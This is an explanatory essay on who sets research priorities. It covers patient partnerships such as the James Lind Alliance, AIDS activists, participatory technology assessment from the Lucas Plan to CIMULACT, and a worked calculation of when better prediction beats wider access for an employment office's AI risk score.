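The best-known evidence that research does not match the priorities of patients and clinicians concerns osteoarthritis of the knee. In 2000, Tallon and colleagues compared published studies of treatments for it with what patients, rheumatologists, physiotherapists and general practitioners wanted studied. According to Crowe and colleagues' summary, the vast majority of the studies were drug trials, but none of the four groups had much enthusiasm for them. Patients and clinicians wanted more rigorous tests of physiotherapy and surgery, and better evidence on education and ways of coping. The rheumatologists' lack of enthusiasm for drug trials is more telling than the physiotherapists', because rheumatologists prescribe the drugs, while physiotherapists might be expected to favour research on physiotherapy.

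Tallon's study covered only one condition, and it was part of the reason for founding the Alliance. Crowe and colleagues later looked for the same mismatch across the Alliance's first 14 partnerships, on conditions that included asthma, schizophrenia, eczema and stroke. The partnerships listed 149 priorities, which mentioned 126 treatments. For comparison, Crowe and colleagues used an international registry to count the treatments in 1,682 trials that recruited patients in the UK.

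| | Drugs, vaccines and biological products | All other treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Partnerships' priorities | 18% | 82% |
| Non-commercial trials | 37% | 63% |
| Commercial trials | 86% | 14% |

Companies pay for trials of products they can sell, so the commercial figure is unsurprising. The gap between 18 and 37 per cent is more interesting because charities and public funders are free to study something else.

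That gap is hard to interpret. The trials came from across medicine, whereas the 14 partnerships included cleft lip, urinary incontinence and pressure ulcers, for which a new drug is not the obvious answer. The evidence check may also have lowered the share of drugs in the priorities, because it removes questions that researchers have already answered. If researchers have mostly tested drugs, many of those questions will be about drugs. Crowe and colleagues note that some studies of non-drug treatments would not appear in the registry. Katherine Cowan, who co-wrote the study, is also a senior adviser to the Alliance. Tallon's comparison avoids the difference in conditions because it covers a single disease, which is a good reason to think at least part of the mismatch is real.

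Crowe and colleagues suggest two causes besides commercial interest. First, researchers may never think of some questions. Stephen Holgate, a professor who chaired a national group for respiratory research, said that without the asthma partnership nobody would have identified breathing exercises as a subject with so much support. A funder later paid for a randomised trial of the exercises. Second, drug trials are usually easier to design, run and interpret than trials of psychological therapy or a reorganised service. Wang and colleagues suspected that the makers of AI benchmarks similarly chose what was convenient.

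*Priorities of patients, caregivers and health‐care professionals for health research* (Levelink, Voigt‐Barbarowicz and Brütt, 2020) analysed 331 priorities from 34 published lists. People with the condition or their carers made up at least a third of those who ranked each list. Nearly half of the priorities, 148, were about treatment. Of these, 25 concerned medication and almost as many, 24, concerned therapies such as physiotherapy and speech therapy. Another 62 priorities were about patients themselves, including how they cope with an illness and what they need to know about it.

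In *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*, Crocker, Moore and colleagues (2024) combined 515 priorities from 51 British partnerships that published between 2016 and 2020, and found 89 themes that recurred across areas of health. The benefits and risks of drugs came up in 25 priorities, of physical treatments in 33 and of surgery in 39. Quality of life came up in 70. These numbers can't be added together, because one priority can belong to several themes, and many asked for the best treatment of any kind.

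Crocker and colleagues began with the classification that British health funders use to sort their grants, which had no separate code for research on quality of life. Workshops with patients and carers led them to add that theme, along with others on families and the social effects of illness. A funder that relied only on the original classification could therefore have had trouble noticing that it was neglecting a subject patients cared about.

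Patients and clinicians agree on the partnerships' lists together, so the lists can hide differences between the two groups. In *Identifying research priorities for pituitary adenoma surgery*, 155 people chose the ten most important questions from a list of 33 about surgery for a tumour of the pituitary gland. Only three questions appeared in both the professionals' top ten and the top ten of patients, carers and charities. Patients and their supporters favoured questions about long-term results, quality of life and communication, while professionals favoured diagnosis and new techniques. The organisers sent 21 questions to the final workshop so that both top tens would be represented.

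Patients sometimes want laboratory science too. The smell and taste list includes nerve pathways, stem cells and genetics. Patients have good reason to care about basic biology when no effective treatment is available.

### What happened to the lists

In 2020, Staley and colleagues knew of no formal audit of how many Top 10 questions had received funding. They interviewed 20 people with knowledge of 25 partnerships, and many of those who had led a partnership kept their own tallies. The partnership on mild to moderate hearing loss, for instance, had identified nine funded projects on its priorities, ranging from studentships to a feasibility study.

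A tally like this doesn't show whether the list made a difference, because the researchers might have done the same work without it. In the interviews, researchers tended to use a Top 10 to strengthen the case for a study they already planned. Staley and colleagues heard of nobody who had changed plans to take up a priority or dropped a subject because it was not on a list. They interviewed only a few researchers, so there may well be exceptions. Some researchers said a list had given them the confidence to keep applying for a grant.

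Childhood cancer research has been counted more systematically, but the count has the same difficulty. *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance Children's Cancer Priority Setting Partnership Priorities?* (2026) matched British research grants to the partnership's questions. The first priority, more effective and "kinder" treatments with fewer side effects, was the main aim of 289 studies and had linked funding of £94.2 million. The second, why children develop cancer and whether it can be prevented, was the main aim of 63 studies and had linked funding of £16.6 million. The question about relapse was the main aim of 36 studies.

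Every study in the sample matched at least one priority, so the partnership's apparent success may only reflect how broad its priorities are. If no cancer study falls outside them, funders can comply without changing anything. Some of the people whom Staley and colleagues interviewed feared that researchers would squeeze a favourite idea into a broad priority or claim a link without justifying it.

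More specific questions can also run into problems after publication. One funder issued a call for proposals on a Top 10 question without talking to anyone from the partnership. According to the partnership's leader, the call was so poorly worded that nobody could write a proposal for it, and the money went unspent. In response to a priority about continence in disabled children, the NIHR asked for a survey of current practice in the health service. Parents pointed out that the survey would miss whatever families had worked out for themselves. The researchers added this to their application and won the funding, and two of the parents joined the study as co-investigators.

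Whether priorities get researched also depends largely on whether anyone keeps promoting them after the list is published. By then, steering groups are often exhausted and out of money. The person who led the partnerships on both eczema and cellulitis, a skin infection, told Staley and colleagues that the Eczema Society supported the eczema partnership, but no organisation existed for cellulitis, and that partnership lost momentum. Lyme disease did have a patient organisation, but doctors dispute the origin and treatment of its chronic form, and no clinical researchers would join the steering group. Seven years later, nobody in the UK had addressed the Lyme disease priorities.

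Doctors who specialise in emergency care for children found it easier to get their own priorities studied. In 2015, a research network in the UK and Ireland published priorities that it had gathered from its members, without patients or families. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities*, the 2026 update, reports that the network has since addressed most of them in studies across several hospitals, and that the results changed national guidelines. The network could do this because the people who wrote the list also ran the studies. They may have listed what they were going to study anyway, and the update acknowledges that members could have had their own research agendas.

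Even a good partnership's Top 10 ranks questions only within one field. It gives no reason to move money from cancer to cellulitis, for example. Palliative care already had a James Lind partnership before the update reported in *Setting research priorities for palliative and end-of-life care* (2026), but in 2022 the field still received only £6.47 million of the £2.79 billion that the UK spent on health research, or 0.23 per cent. The employment office would have to compare four unlike candidates from the start, which is harder than ranking questions within one field.

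Some lists have been useful outside research. The tinnitus partnership noticed that there were no clinical guidelines for children and brought together a group to draft some. Canada's partnership on dementia influenced the government's national strategy, which now gives more attention to stigma and early treatment.

### Who takes part and who is missing

The Alliance excludes drug companies from the ranking, along with researchers who are not also clinicians, patients or carers. According to its guidebook, they could have a vested interest in the result and already have other ways to influence research. Researchers may still sit on a steering group and help turn the final list into studies.

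This rule can exclude important questions. One academic who had led a partnership told Staley and colleagues that some basic science questions would never come up in one, although they could be vital to medical progress. This may be why none of the charities interviewed had decided to fund only Top 10 questions.

Patients who have no contact with the organisers are harder to include. Partnerships advertise their surveys largely through charities, professional bodies and social media, so they are likely to reach people who already belong to a patient group and are comfortable putting a research question into writing. According to the guidebook, a steering group may not be able to represent everyone it serves, and its members should find ways to reach those it does not represent.

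In *The potential role of AI in research priority setting exercises*, Garry, Tomlinson and Lohan (2025) list poor representation of hard-to-reach groups, especially in poorer countries, as a common criticism of priority-setting exercises in general. All 34 lists in the review by Levelink and colleagues came from Western countries, half from the UK. In the British lists that Crocker and colleagues combined, only eight of 515 priorities were about reducing health inequalities. The absence of poorer patients might explain this, but questions about a single disease may also be less likely to mention inequality.

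### How AIDS activists changed medical trials

In *Impure Science* (1996), the sociologist Steven Epstein describes how people with AIDS in the United States gained influence over research in the late 1980s without being invited to take part. The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) began in New York in March 1987. That month, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a medicine, approved AZT, the first drug against HIV.

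AIDS activists objected to how researchers tested drugs. Some trials gave half the participants a placebo, even though people with AIDS often died within a year or two. Many trials barred participants from taking other medicines, including some that prevented deadly infections. People who didn't qualify for a trial usually had no legal way to get the drug being tested. In October 1988, more than a thousand protesters gathered outside the FDA's headquarters in Maryland.

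Protest got the activists a hearing, but they also had to know what to ask for. Members of ACT UP's Treatment and Data Committee, most of whom had no scientific training, taught themselves virology, trial design and drug regulation with help from Iris Long, a chemist in the group.

The activists could then make a scientific argument as well as a moral one. Participants in placebo trials were sharing their pills or having chemists test them to find out who had the real drug, so a strict trial could produce worse data than a more flexible one that people were willing to stick to. Some statisticians already thought that trials should admit a wider range of patients, closer to those doctors would later treat, and the activists allied with them.

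In June 1989, ACT UP handed out its own agenda for treatment research at the international AIDS conference in Montreal. That summer Anthony Fauci, who directed the federal institute responsible for AIDS trials, backed a "parallel track" to give promising drugs to people who could not join a trial. Activists demonstrated at the National Institutes of Health in May 1990, and around that time they gained places on the committees that planned the government's AIDS trials.

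The activists also influenced what researchers studied. Government scientists concentrated on drugs against the virus, while activists wanted more work on the infections that were killing people. Networks of community doctors in New York and San Francisco tested inhaled pentamidine against a common and often fatal pneumonia. The FDA approved it for that use in 1989, relying on data from community trials.

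Pharmaceutical companies and conservative critics of regulation also wanted the FDA to move faster, so the activists cannot take all the credit for faster access to drugs. The changes in trial design are easier to trace to the activists, because they argued for these changes in detail and then sat on the committees.

Their success led to a quarrel over who spoke for people with AIDS. The activists who had learned the science were mostly white, middle-class gay men, and women and people of colour in the movement said that their own needs were coming second. Women in ACT UP objected to a federal trial of AZT in pregnant women, arguing that it treated the mothers mainly as a means of protecting their babies. In 1994, the trial showed that AZT cut transmission to the child by about two-thirds. This result was very valuable, but it did not show what treatment would do for the women themselves.

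In 1991, some members of ACT UP proposed a six-month halt to meetings with government officials. The group's treatment activists had spent years winning those meetings, and early in 1992 some of them left to form the Treatment Action Group. Its members had become more cautious about fast approval. When a company sought early approval of the drug saquinavir in 1994, the Treatment Action Group asked the FDA to require a large trial first. Other AIDS organisations opposed this because they did not want sick people to wait for the drug.

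By then, well-informed activists could give officials opposite answers about what people with AIDS wanted. A priority-setting partnership has an orderly way of dealing with such disagreements. But the AIDS activists could make life difficult for officials who ignored them, while the Lyme disease partnership had no similar way to put pressure on researchers who stayed away.

### Patients and AI in health

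Recent exercises on AI in health have given patients some say, but often only after researchers had chosen the problem. *Patient and public involvement workshop to shape artificial intelligence-supported connected asthma self-management* describes a workshop on three possible uses of AI, which the researchers had chosen before they met the patients. The researchers had drawn on earlier research into the features that patients wanted, but a patient who thought AI should help with a fourth problem would have been too late to propose it at the workshop.

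When asked how AI should enter health care, people tend to put safeguards first. In *Patient- and Caregiver-Informed Considerations for the Design and Implementation of Generative AI–Supported Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (2026), nine patients and carers rated seven recommendations. Developing standards for transparent, safe and secure use had the most support, with eight of the nine rating it extremely important. *Towards clinical implementation of artificial intelligence in cancer care* (2026) reports on a Vancouver workshop that sought the views of both patients and professionals. Its 48 participants produced 265 statements about AI, which fell into two main clusters, one about challenges and safeguards and the other about clinical benefits and efficiency. A panel of 13 experts sorted and rated the statements, so the results do not show how patients would rank them.

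Experts working on their own have set different priorities. In *Research priorities for data science and artificial intelligence in global health*, Sheikh, Ozoh and colleagues had 51 experts score 155 research ideas on criteria including feasibility, likely effect on disease and fairness. Epidemic preparedness, including the use of AI to predict outbreaks, ranked highest. This doesn't mean that patients would have rejected it, because the experts were comparing uses of AI across the world, while the patients in the other exercises were considering a narrower question.

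AI-Multiply is a British project that uses health records to study people with several long-term conditions who take many medicines. Early on, its researchers asked a group that began with 30 members of the public what it would be useful for AI to predict. The group suggested quality of life, satisfaction with care, periods of wellness, and how often and how quickly things go wrong. They were uneasy about predicting death, and wanted to know who would see such a prediction (Thompson, Bartle and colleagues, 2025, *Public and Patient Involvement in Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Healthcare Research*).

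The measures the researchers chose themselves included death and readmission to hospital, which health services commonly use and the records contained. According to a project log, the data did not include quality of life, periods of wellness or independence. The members of the public were surprised by how little of their care the records linked, since dentists, pharmacists and specialists often keep separate ones. One of them described the work as "more focused on what researchers wanted and what data was available".

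Thompson and colleagues report that the tension eased with time, particularly as people came to understand the limits of the data. Good explanations and growing trust probably helped. But the patients also seem to have done most of the adjusting on this point, because the records did not change. A James Lind partnership can put a question at the top of its list even when nobody has data on it, because researchers can collect the data in a new study. AI-Multiply had to choose from what health services had already recorded.

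## How workers and citizens have tried to set the agenda for technology

Patients in a James Lind partnership choose among research questions about one illness. Workers and members of the public have sometimes wanted a broader say, over which technologies a company, a parliament or a research funder develops. Researchers and participants have recorded four such attempts in enough detail to compare them. In one, engineers at a military supplier proposed making dialysis machines. In another, organisers asked more than a thousand Europeans what future they wanted.

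The results were very uneven. One explanation is that a process like this works only if its organisers tie it to a budget or a decision-maker before it starts.

### The Lucas Plan

Lucas Aerospace made aircraft systems at 13 British sites, and about half of its output was for defence. Between 1970 and 1975 it laid off some 5,000 workers. *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry* (McLoughlin, 2017) describes how Lucas shop stewards, the workplace union representatives, formed a "combine committee" across all the sites. They had concluded that ordinary union protest was not saving jobs and that military orders would always depend on politics. In November 1974 about 33 of them met Tony Benn, the industry secretary in the new Labour government, who encouraged them to write their own corporate plan.

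Each factory's steward brought ideas to the committee's quarterly meetings. The committee also approached academics, and it revived medical and social products that the company had abandoned, according to *The Lucas Plan*, an account in an online archive on workers' control. The stewards backed up the proposals with an inventory of the firm's skills and equipment and an analysis of markets, as MayDay Rooms' *Lucas Plan* describes. In January 1976 they presented the result to journalists upstairs in a London pub. It had about 200 pages and 150 products, including:

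- the "hobcart", a vehicle for children with spina bifida, which already existed as a prototype;
- dialysis machines for people with kidney disease;
- heat pumps, which use the same principle as a refrigerator to heat a building;
- a bus that could also run on railway tracks;
- wind turbines and hybrid power packs.

The plan's first aim was to protect jobs, and its second was to include products that would be "socially useful to the community at large", as quoted in the journal International Socialism. The workers were stakeholders in the first aim because they were losing their jobs. On dialysis, they were closer to developers, because they knew what they could build and looked for needs it would meet.

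The management refused to negotiate over the plan. It replied that defence cuts had hardly affected the company, which expected military orders to bring in about £200 million over the next decade. It also argued that aircraft were socially useful, since people needed civil aircraft for business and pleasure and the country needed military ones for defence. Mike Cooley, one of the leading stewards, thought the company was mainly concerned about power shifting to its workers.

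The stewards then asked the government for help, but Benn no longer ran the industry department. The new ministers sent them to the Confederation of Shipbuilding and Engineering Unions, whose constitution did not provide for recognising a combine committee. One minister, Les Huckfield, also argued against moving quickly on economic grounds. He said a large shift to civil production would take about five years and heavy investment, and the new jobs might displace workers in firms that already made similar products.

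Some critics on the left also had doubts. Reviewing a book about the plan in 1982, Grahame Thompson argued that a product could be feasible and useful without being financially viable, and that the stewards should have concentrated on fewer products. These objections were reasonable, but the stewards were counting on the state as the main customer. The government was asking whether there was a market for more dialysis machines, and the answer depended partly on whether it would buy them.

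Lucas never adopted the plan. Some of the stewards helped set up a centre for alternative technology at a London polytechnic, and engineers there built a working prototype of the road-rail bus. In the 1980s the Greater London Council's enterprise board, with Cooley as its technology director, opened workshops where Londoners could develop their own products. The workshops lost their main backer when the national government abolished the council in 1986. Heat pumps, wind turbines and hybrid engines have since become ordinary products, but engineers elsewhere were already working on them, so it is hard to credit the Lucas workers for this.

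### Danish consensus conferences

Denmark gave ordinary citizens a regular way to reach its politicians. Parliament set up the Danish Board of Technology in 1986 to encourage public debate about technology and give independent advice (Heierbacher, *The Danish Board of Technology*). The board was best known for its consensus conferences and held more than 20 of them, according to Participedia, an online collection of public participation cases.

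The board chose the subject, usually several months before Parliament had to deal with it. It then recruited a panel of 12 to 16 lay people, who spent two weekends studying the subject and deciding what they wanted to know. *Scenario workshops and consensus conferences* (Andersen and Jæger, 1999) identifies the citizens' control of the conference agenda as the defining feature of the method. Experts, interest groups and policymakers then answered the panel's questions in public. Afterwards the panel wrote a document that all its members could accept. *The Danish Consensus Conference*, a critical evaluation of the method, stresses that this agreement was not meant to come from a majority vote or bargaining.

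Setting the questions gives a panel influence, because a subject like gene therapy raises many of them. Scientists might want to discuss which diseases to treat first. The 1995 conference on gene therapy also considered whether Denmark should allow the treatment at all, and how it might change people's view of themselves and of disease. But the panel could not switch to a problem it thought more urgent, such as hospital waiting lists, because the board had already chosen the subject.

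The early conferences show the clearest signs of an effect on policy. After a 1987 conference on gene technology in industry and agriculture, Parliament decided not to fund work on animals in a gene technology research programme. A 1989 conference was about irradiating food, which kills bacteria and makes food last longer. Parliament then opposed irradiation for everything except dry spices.

Politicians might have made the same decisions anyway, since both technologies were already controversial. In *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) studied one of the world's most admired models of public participation by surveying and interviewing members of the Danish Parliament. Joss concluded that public participation should help elected institutions to assess technology, not replace them, and that it was more likely to work where civil society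 was strong and articulate. Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, wrote that researchers had still asked few empirical questions about how the board's projects worked.

### The British dialogue on nanotechnology

In 2008 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British research funder, had £15 million for research on nanotechnology in healthcare. Nanotechnology uses materials and devices on the scale of billionths of a metre. The field was too broad for one funding call, so the council planned to support only one or two areas.

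Richard Jones, a physicist who advised the council and sat on the dialogue's steering committee, describes the process in Soft Machines' *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*. The council first consulted academics, doctors and industry, who narrowed the field to six possible areas. It then paid a research company to hold workshops in London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea. Each location had 22 lay participants, who met twice, read material approved by experts and questioned scientists and social scientists. Council staff also attended, which many participants took as a sign that the council was serious.

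The participants saw good and bad sides to all six areas, but they clearly preferred technologies that gave people more control over their own health.

| Area | Public response |
|---|---|
| Preventing disease and diagnosing it early | First choice, because people could use the information to change how they lived |
| Delivering drugs to the right part of the body | Second choice, for treating serious diseases with fewer side effects |
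| Controlling germs, for example with antimicrobial surfaces | Lower priority |
| Materials that help the body to regenerate | Lower priority |
| Discovering new drugs | Lukewarm, because drug companies seemed likely to benefit |
| "Theranostics", devices that diagnose a condition and treat it automatically | The strongest misgivings, because people feared losing control |

The council's nanotechnology advisers, about a dozen experts from universities and industry, made the final recommendation. They chose the public's two favourites, and the council issued the call in June 2008. Corbyn (2008), in *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public*, reported that Jones knew of no other public consultation, in Britain or elsewhere, that had tangibly determined funding. (The Danish decision of 1987 may be an earlier example.)

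The match between the public's ranking and the call is weaker evidence of public influence than it appears. In Soft Machines' *Grand challenges for UK nanotechnology*, written before the dialogue, Jones had already named drug delivery and rapid diagnosis as examples of what the call might cover, so the experts could well have chosen both without asking anyone. The omission of theranostics is better evidence, because Jones told Corbyn that scientists had been "really excited" by the idea.

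The council played down the dialogue's effect. In a reply published by Times Higher Education, it wrote that the dialogue had contributed to the decision alongside advice from researchers and users, and that the council still accepted proposals in every area of nanotechnology within its remit. Scientists who wanted to work on theranostics had therefore lost access to one call but could still seek other public funding.

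Jack Stilgoe, then at the think-tank Demos, told Corbyn that the real test would be how different the research projects looked. The council promised to tell applicants and reviewers about the participants' concerns. Labmate Online reports that two projects with three years of funding from the healthcare call later received money to scale up their technologies. This later funding does not show that the public had changed the research.

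### CIMULACT

The Danish Board of Technology later coordinated a much larger exercise called CIMULACT (Citizen and Multi-Actor Consultation on Horizon 2020). It ran from 2015 to 2018 and aimed to influence Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme, which also paid for it. Unlike the British dialogue, it began without a list of options. Hebáková, Ratinger and colleagues (2018), in *Report on the impact of the project*, set out the steps:

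1. More than 1,000 people in 30 countries wrote 179 visions of a desirable future. The organisers looked for a wide mix of ages, education and occupations, not a statistically representative sample.
2. Project partners and outside experts grouped the visions into 26 social needs.
3. About 100 citizens, experts and project partners met in Milan and turned the needs into 48 outlines for research programmes.
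4. Another 977 people improved the outlines at national workshops, while 3,458 took part in an online consultation to rate them.
5. In December 2016, project partners, experts and 16 officers from the European Commission revised the results and selected 23 final topics.

Citizens supplied the visions on which the final topics were based, but they had no part in the last step. Organisers asked them for positive visions, which may help to explain why few concerned security and why none of the final topics matched the security part of Horizon 2020.

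Rosa, Gudowsky and Warnke (2018), who had all worked on CIMULACT, examined whether the project had produced anything that experts would not have proposed. *But do they deliver?* compared 46 CIMULACT topics, including those that missed the final selection, with 16 expert reports on future research. Two readers searched each report for passages that matched a topic, which gave each topic a coverage score from 0 to 16. Two assessors then rated how closely the passages agreed with the topic. A score of 0 meant no match, 1 that the report discussed the subject but with different goals or a different perspective, 2 that it broadly agreed but missed key parts, and 3 that it agreed very closely.

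Rosa and colleagues converted the agreement ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and combined the two measures:

combined score = coverage × agreement ÷ 16

A topic would score 100 per cent if all 16 reports covered it and agreed with it completely. No topic reached 50 per cent, and only 12 scored above 25 per cent. Rosa and colleagues concluded that nearly three-quarters of the topics offered something significantly different from the expert reports.

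This overstates the difference, because the formula counts missing coverage twice. The published agreement scores are consistent with an average over all 16 reports that counts a report as zero if it did not mention the topic. Multiplying by coverage then lowers the topic's score again for the same missing reports. The last column corrects for this by showing the average agreement among only the reports that mentioned each topic, for the five topics that Rosa and colleagues discuss in detail.

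| Topic | Reports covering it | Combined score | Agreement where covered (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology as a means of well-being | 9 of 16 | 15.2% | 1.4 |
| Good food research | 11 of 16 | 24.3% | 1.5 |
| Evidence-based personalised healthcare | 12 of 16 | 33.6% | 1.8 |
| Sustainable and liveable cities | 12 of 16 | 37.5% | 2.0 |
| Data for all | 13 of 16 | 45.7% | 2.1 |

Experts who wrote about the same subjects agreed fairly well with the citizens' topics. Some of the remaining gap may not be specific to experts and citizens, since two expert reports might also disagree with each other. Rosa and colleagues did not score the expert reports against one another, so there is no baseline for how much disagreement to expect.

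The wording of the topics is more informative than the scores. Citizens and experts mostly wanted research on the same subjects, including data security and devices that monitor a person's health, but they differed on what the research was for and who should take part in it. On food, the experts linked biotechnology to higher yields and more efficient use of land, while the CIMULACT topic covered its effects on health and the environment. The CIMULACT topic on health monitoring included training for both doctors and patients, which the experts rarely mentioned. On data, the experts often assumed that companies would own both the data and the analysis, while the goals of the CIMULACT topic were open access and teaching people to use data in their own communities.

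Experts also helped write the CIMULACT topics, so these differences do not come only from citizens. The differences still suggest that a list of subjects alone would lose much of what the citizens added. For example, an official could fund research on personalised healthcare and record that the public had asked for it, but leave out the training.

This makes the main evidence of CIMULACT's success hard to interpret. Hebáková and colleagues found that 15 of the project's 23 final topics overlapped with the EU's research programme for 2018 to 2020, but they acknowledge that overlap does not show that anyone had used the topics. The European Commission surveyed 215 policy officers, and 23 responded. Only three of them had used CIMULACT's results in writing the programme. One had merged three of its topics into a single new one, but most of the 23 had not followed the project at all. Officers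 who had used the results were probably more likely to respond, so the share among all 215 may be even lower.

Two officers said that the results had come too late. The project's final topics were ready ten months before the programme was published, but officials said they would have needed them more than a year ahead. Some officials had used the results to justify topics they had already drafted.

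### Why some attempts had an effect

The nanotechnology dialogue is the best fit for the explanation about budgets and decision-makers, because the EPSRC had a budget, a date and a decision to make before it recruited any participants. The Danish conferences fit fairly well, since Parliament had created the board and the timing followed Parliament's agenda.

CIMULACT fits this pattern less easily. The European Commission paid for the project, its full name included the name of the programme it was meant to influence, and Commission officers helped to select the final topics. The project was formally tied to a very large budget from the start, but the people who wrote the programme had not agreed to use the results, and many barely knew about them. The Lucas workers had encouragement from Benn, a minister, before they finished their plan, but he did not run the company and had left his department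 by the time the company rejected their proposals.

A tie to an institution or a sympathetic politician is therefore not enough. A narrower explanation is still plausible: someone with the power to decide must have a specific decision to make by a set date and agree beforehand to take the result into account.

Even this version may partly confuse cause and effect, because decision-makers can most easily promise to act on people's answers when they would accept any likely answer. The EPSRC intended to fund nanomedicine anyway, and its experts had helped to draw up all six options. Lucas's managers would have had to risk profitable military work and share control over what the company made, so they were unlikely to agree to the plan in advance. An employment office could promise to build whichever of four AI projects its jobseekers preferred, but would find it much harder to promise to act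 on a request for more counsellors instead.

The Danish panels and the British participants had the clearest effects and the least freedom to choose the problem. The Danish panels received a subject and the British participants a list of six, while the Lucas workers and the CIMULACT citizens could propose almost anything. Four well-known cases are too few to separate the effect of a prior commitment from the effect of a modest request.

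A prior commitment is also not always necessary. The American AIDS activists began without one and still changed drug trials through protest and scientific argument. The Lucas workers had at least as much technical knowledge as the activists, but the ministers and the union confederation they needed as allies would not pressure the company.

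## Testing whether AI suits a problem

Jobseekers who ask for more counsellors instead of an AI system may be right, and an employment office can partly check this by calculation. A suitability test compares AI with other uses of the same money. It matters whoever proposed the problem, because patients and caseworkers can also ask for something that AI does badly. These tests are most exact for systems that predict something about people, like the employment office's risk score, and much rougher for language models.

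### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) describes two policymakers. One faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance. This policymaker needs to know whether dancing causes rain, which even a perfect weather forecast would not show. The other sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work, and only needs to know how likely it is to rain.

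Most real decisions contain some of both. Let D stand for the decision, Y for the outcome (here, rain) and π for the payoff. In slightly simplified notation, the effect of the decision on the payoff is:

dπ/dD = ∂π/∂D + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂D)

The first term is the direct value of the decision, taking the outcome as given. An umbrella is worth more in heavy rain, so estimating this term requires predicting Y. The part in brackets is the value of the decision through its effect on the outcome. It includes ∂Y/∂D, which is how much the decision changes the outcome. Estimating that requires evidence about causes, such as a randomised trial. Umbrellas do not affect the weather, so for them the part in brackets is zero. A rain dance has no value apart from any rain it brings, so for it the first term is zero.

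Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement. The operation costs about $15,000 and takes months to recover from, so a patient who dies soon afterwards has suffered for nothing. The researchers used earlier insurance claims to predict which of 98,090 older Americans would die between one and 12 months after surgery. Overall, 4.2 per cent died in that period. Among the 1 per cent whom the model rated most at risk, about 44 per cent died, according to the paper's table (its text gives 56 per cent). If surgeons operated on lower-risk patients instead of the riskiest tenth, they would avoid an estimated 10,512 futile operations a year across Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people.

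They would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year, nearly four in five of the patients turned away. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the payoff as known, and they found no sign that the riskiest patients had more to gain from the operation. But a model cannot predict how many people should wait in pain to prevent one futile operation.

To ration counselling with its risk score, the employment office has to know whether counselling shortens unemployment, as well as who is likely to stay unemployed. Whether counselling works is a causal question, like whether a rain dance brings rain. Kleinberg and colleagues list the length of unemployment among the things worth predicting, but they have in mind workers who use the prediction to decide how much to save and how to look for a job. A jobseeker who expects eight months without a wage can act on that whether or not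 counselling works, just as someone who expects rain can take an umbrella.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a 2025 paper, argues that prediction systems in use are generally policy interventions. Jessica (2025), one of its co-authors, adds in *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* that agencies should evaluate them as interventions, by comparing them with how staff would otherwise have made the decisions.

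### Better predictions or more places

If counselling works, the office can spend its money on better predictions of who needs it or on offering it to more people. The prediction-access ratio divides the gain from reaching more people by the gain from better prediction.

*The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2024) introduced the prediction-access ratio, which is the benefit of reaching slightly more people divided by the benefit of slightly better prediction. In the paper's simplest model, the benefit of a programme varies between people along a bell curve, and the ratio equals γ/α, where γ² is the share of the variation that the predictor explains and α is the share of people the programme can reach. If a predictor explains only 1 per cent of the variation (so γ is 0.1) and the programme can reach 2 per cent of people, the ratio is 5, which strongly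 favours reaching more people over improving the predictor.

*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, by Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, adapts the ratio to offices that want to find the people in most need. It uses four quantities:

- α is the share of people the office can screen, for example by interviewing them;
- β is the share it wants to find, such as the worst-off 20 per cent;
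- R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains, from 0 to 1;
- V is the share of the worst-off whom the office finds.

For an increase of Δα in screening and an increase of ΔR² in accuracy, the ratio is:

[V(α + Δα, β, R²) − V(α, β, R²)] ÷ [V(α, β, R² + ΔR²) − V(α, β, R²)]

The office should screen more people if the cost of doing so, divided by the cost of improving the model, is less than this ratio. Otherwise it should improve the model.

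If outcomes and the model's errors both follow bell curves, V has an exact formula:

V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); ρ) ÷ β, where ρ = √R²

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a cut-off on a standard bell curve, so 20 per cent becomes about −0.84. Φ₂ is the probability that two bell-curve quantities with correlation ρ both fall below their cut-offs, which here means that a person is among both the predicted and the actual worst-off.

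For example, an office might have 1,000 jobseekers, be able to interview 200 of them, and want to find the 200 who are worst off. If its model has an R² of 0.25, the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes (ρ) is 0.5. The bivariate normal distribution function, Φ₂, then gives the share of jobseekers who are both picked by the model and among the 200 worst off. That share is about 0.087, or 87 people. Picking 200 people at random would find 40 of the worst off on average.

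| Option | Interviews | Worst-off people found, out of 200 | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present system | 200 | 87 | 43.6% |
| Interview twice as many | 400 | 138 | 69.0% |
| Raise R² from 0.25 to 0.45 | 200 | 109 | 54.4% |

Doubling the interviews adds 25.4 percentage points, and the better model adds 10.8. The ratio is therefore about 2.4.

Costs can reverse the choice. If an interview costs €100, the 200 extra interviews cost €20,000, and the two options are equally good value when the better model costs about €8,500. The office should therefore pay for interviews if the model costs €15,000, but buy the model if it costs €5,000. At that price the model finds fewer people than the interviews would, but each additional person found costs less.

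Both steps in this example are 0.2, but they are not necessarily equally hard. An office with enough money can hire more interviewers, but it may be unable to raise R² to 0.45 at any cost if the records don't contain the information. Interviews are also a recurring cost, while some of a model's cost comes only once, and the simple rule doesn't account for this difference.

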